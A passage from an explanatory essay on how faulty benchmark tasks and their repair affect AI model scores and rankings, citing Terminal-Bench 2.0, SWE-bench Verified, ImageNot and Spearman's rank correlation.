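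Such a record matters because someone can bias a comparison by making only true corrections. Suppose models J and K are equally good and each scores 80 on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Ten of the tasks have tests that demand an unstated name. J happened to guess five of the names, and K guessed the other five. J's developer reviews only the tasks that J failed, finds five faulty ones, and removes them. K had passed all five, so the scores are now:

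- J: 80 out of 95, or 84 percent
- K: 75 out of 95, or 79 percent

Corrected benchmarks assume that every task the developer removed was faulty. In February, OpenAI chose tasks for review because its own model had failed them. This could have biased corrected scores in that model's favor, but OpenAI used the result to retire the benchmark, not to rescore any models. Dan and colleagues reduced the risk of such bias by reviewing all 731 tasks and studying failures by models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

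### Whether a correct ranking is enough

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt is associated with the view that a benchmark need only put models in the right order, which would make much of this matter less. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that a model's accuracy on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models often does. To test this, researchers used messy web data to build ImageNot, a dataset the same size as the photograph collection ImageNet but as different from it as possible. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models finished in the same order as on ImageNet. The article concludes that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. In *The emerging science of benchmarks*, a talk that also dealt with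 annotators' errors, Hardt (2024) presented such findings as a challenge to conventional wisdom.

If a fault lowers every model's score by about the same amount, their ranking stays the same. Repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands to a computer, provide a recent test of this. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the tasks. In 57 percent of those, the instruction did not match the tests. In 43 percent, something outside the task, such as a website or a software package, had changed since its release, so the task changed without anyone editing it. The team repaired the tasks and ran 19 agents on both versions.

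Some scores rose by more than 10 points, but the ranking changed little. A standard measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agents and d is how many places each one moved. The result was 0.958, which for 19 agents means the squared moves added up to about 48, as they would if twelve agents had each moved two places. No agent moved more than three. *Jais 3* (2026) reports a similar result for nine Arabic benchmarks. Auditors removed 18.2 percent of the questions from one of them, MedAraBench. This raised scores by 9 points on average and by 14 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the models' order was essentially unchanged.

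These tests support the ranking view, at least for models whose scores are far apart. The view helps less with models whose scores are close, which are usually the ones people want to compare. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's tool Claude Code, climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost points. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so only agents that could already solve hard tasks gained much.

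The top agents on SWE-bench Verified have such similar scores that their order means little, even before anyone removes faulty tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs of neighbours at the top of the leaderboard and could not reliably separate the two agents in any pair. It also cites an audit in which removing faulty tasks changed the rankings. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) reports similar ties between neighbouring agents on two other leaderboards and connects them with errors in the tests. Errors can also occur after the tests have run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) accepts the scoring rule as given and examines whether the published software applied it and recorded the results correctly.

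Even a stable ranking can depend on a choice unrelated to faulty tasks. In Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one harness (the software that gives a model its tools) than with another. The gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed more time. The lower-scoring harness had been slower, and whether that makes it worse depends on whether speed is part of the ability being measured. In Pro V2, the ranking depends on the difficulty of the tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks just above Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set, with 94.9 percent against 93.2, but on the 51 hardest tasks it solves 58.8 percent and Sonnet 5 solves 88.2.

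The ranking view doesn't avoid the idea of error either. The arithmetic benchmark ranks B above A, but the corrected key reverses the order, so someone who cares only about order still has to decide which one to trust. An operationalist could choose the order that better predicts how models rank on other tasks, which is close to treating the benchmark as an index. The ImageNot result suggests that such predictions can work well. But if the other tasks have faulty keys of the same kind, and B has memorised those too, the wrong order will predict their rankings very well.

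Some decisions also require more than a ranking of models. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly for its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous abilities, which uses such scores to judge how much a model can do without supervision. Even if GPT-4o held the same rank on both versions of SWE-bench, OpenAI needed to know whether the model could solve a sixth of the problems or a third.
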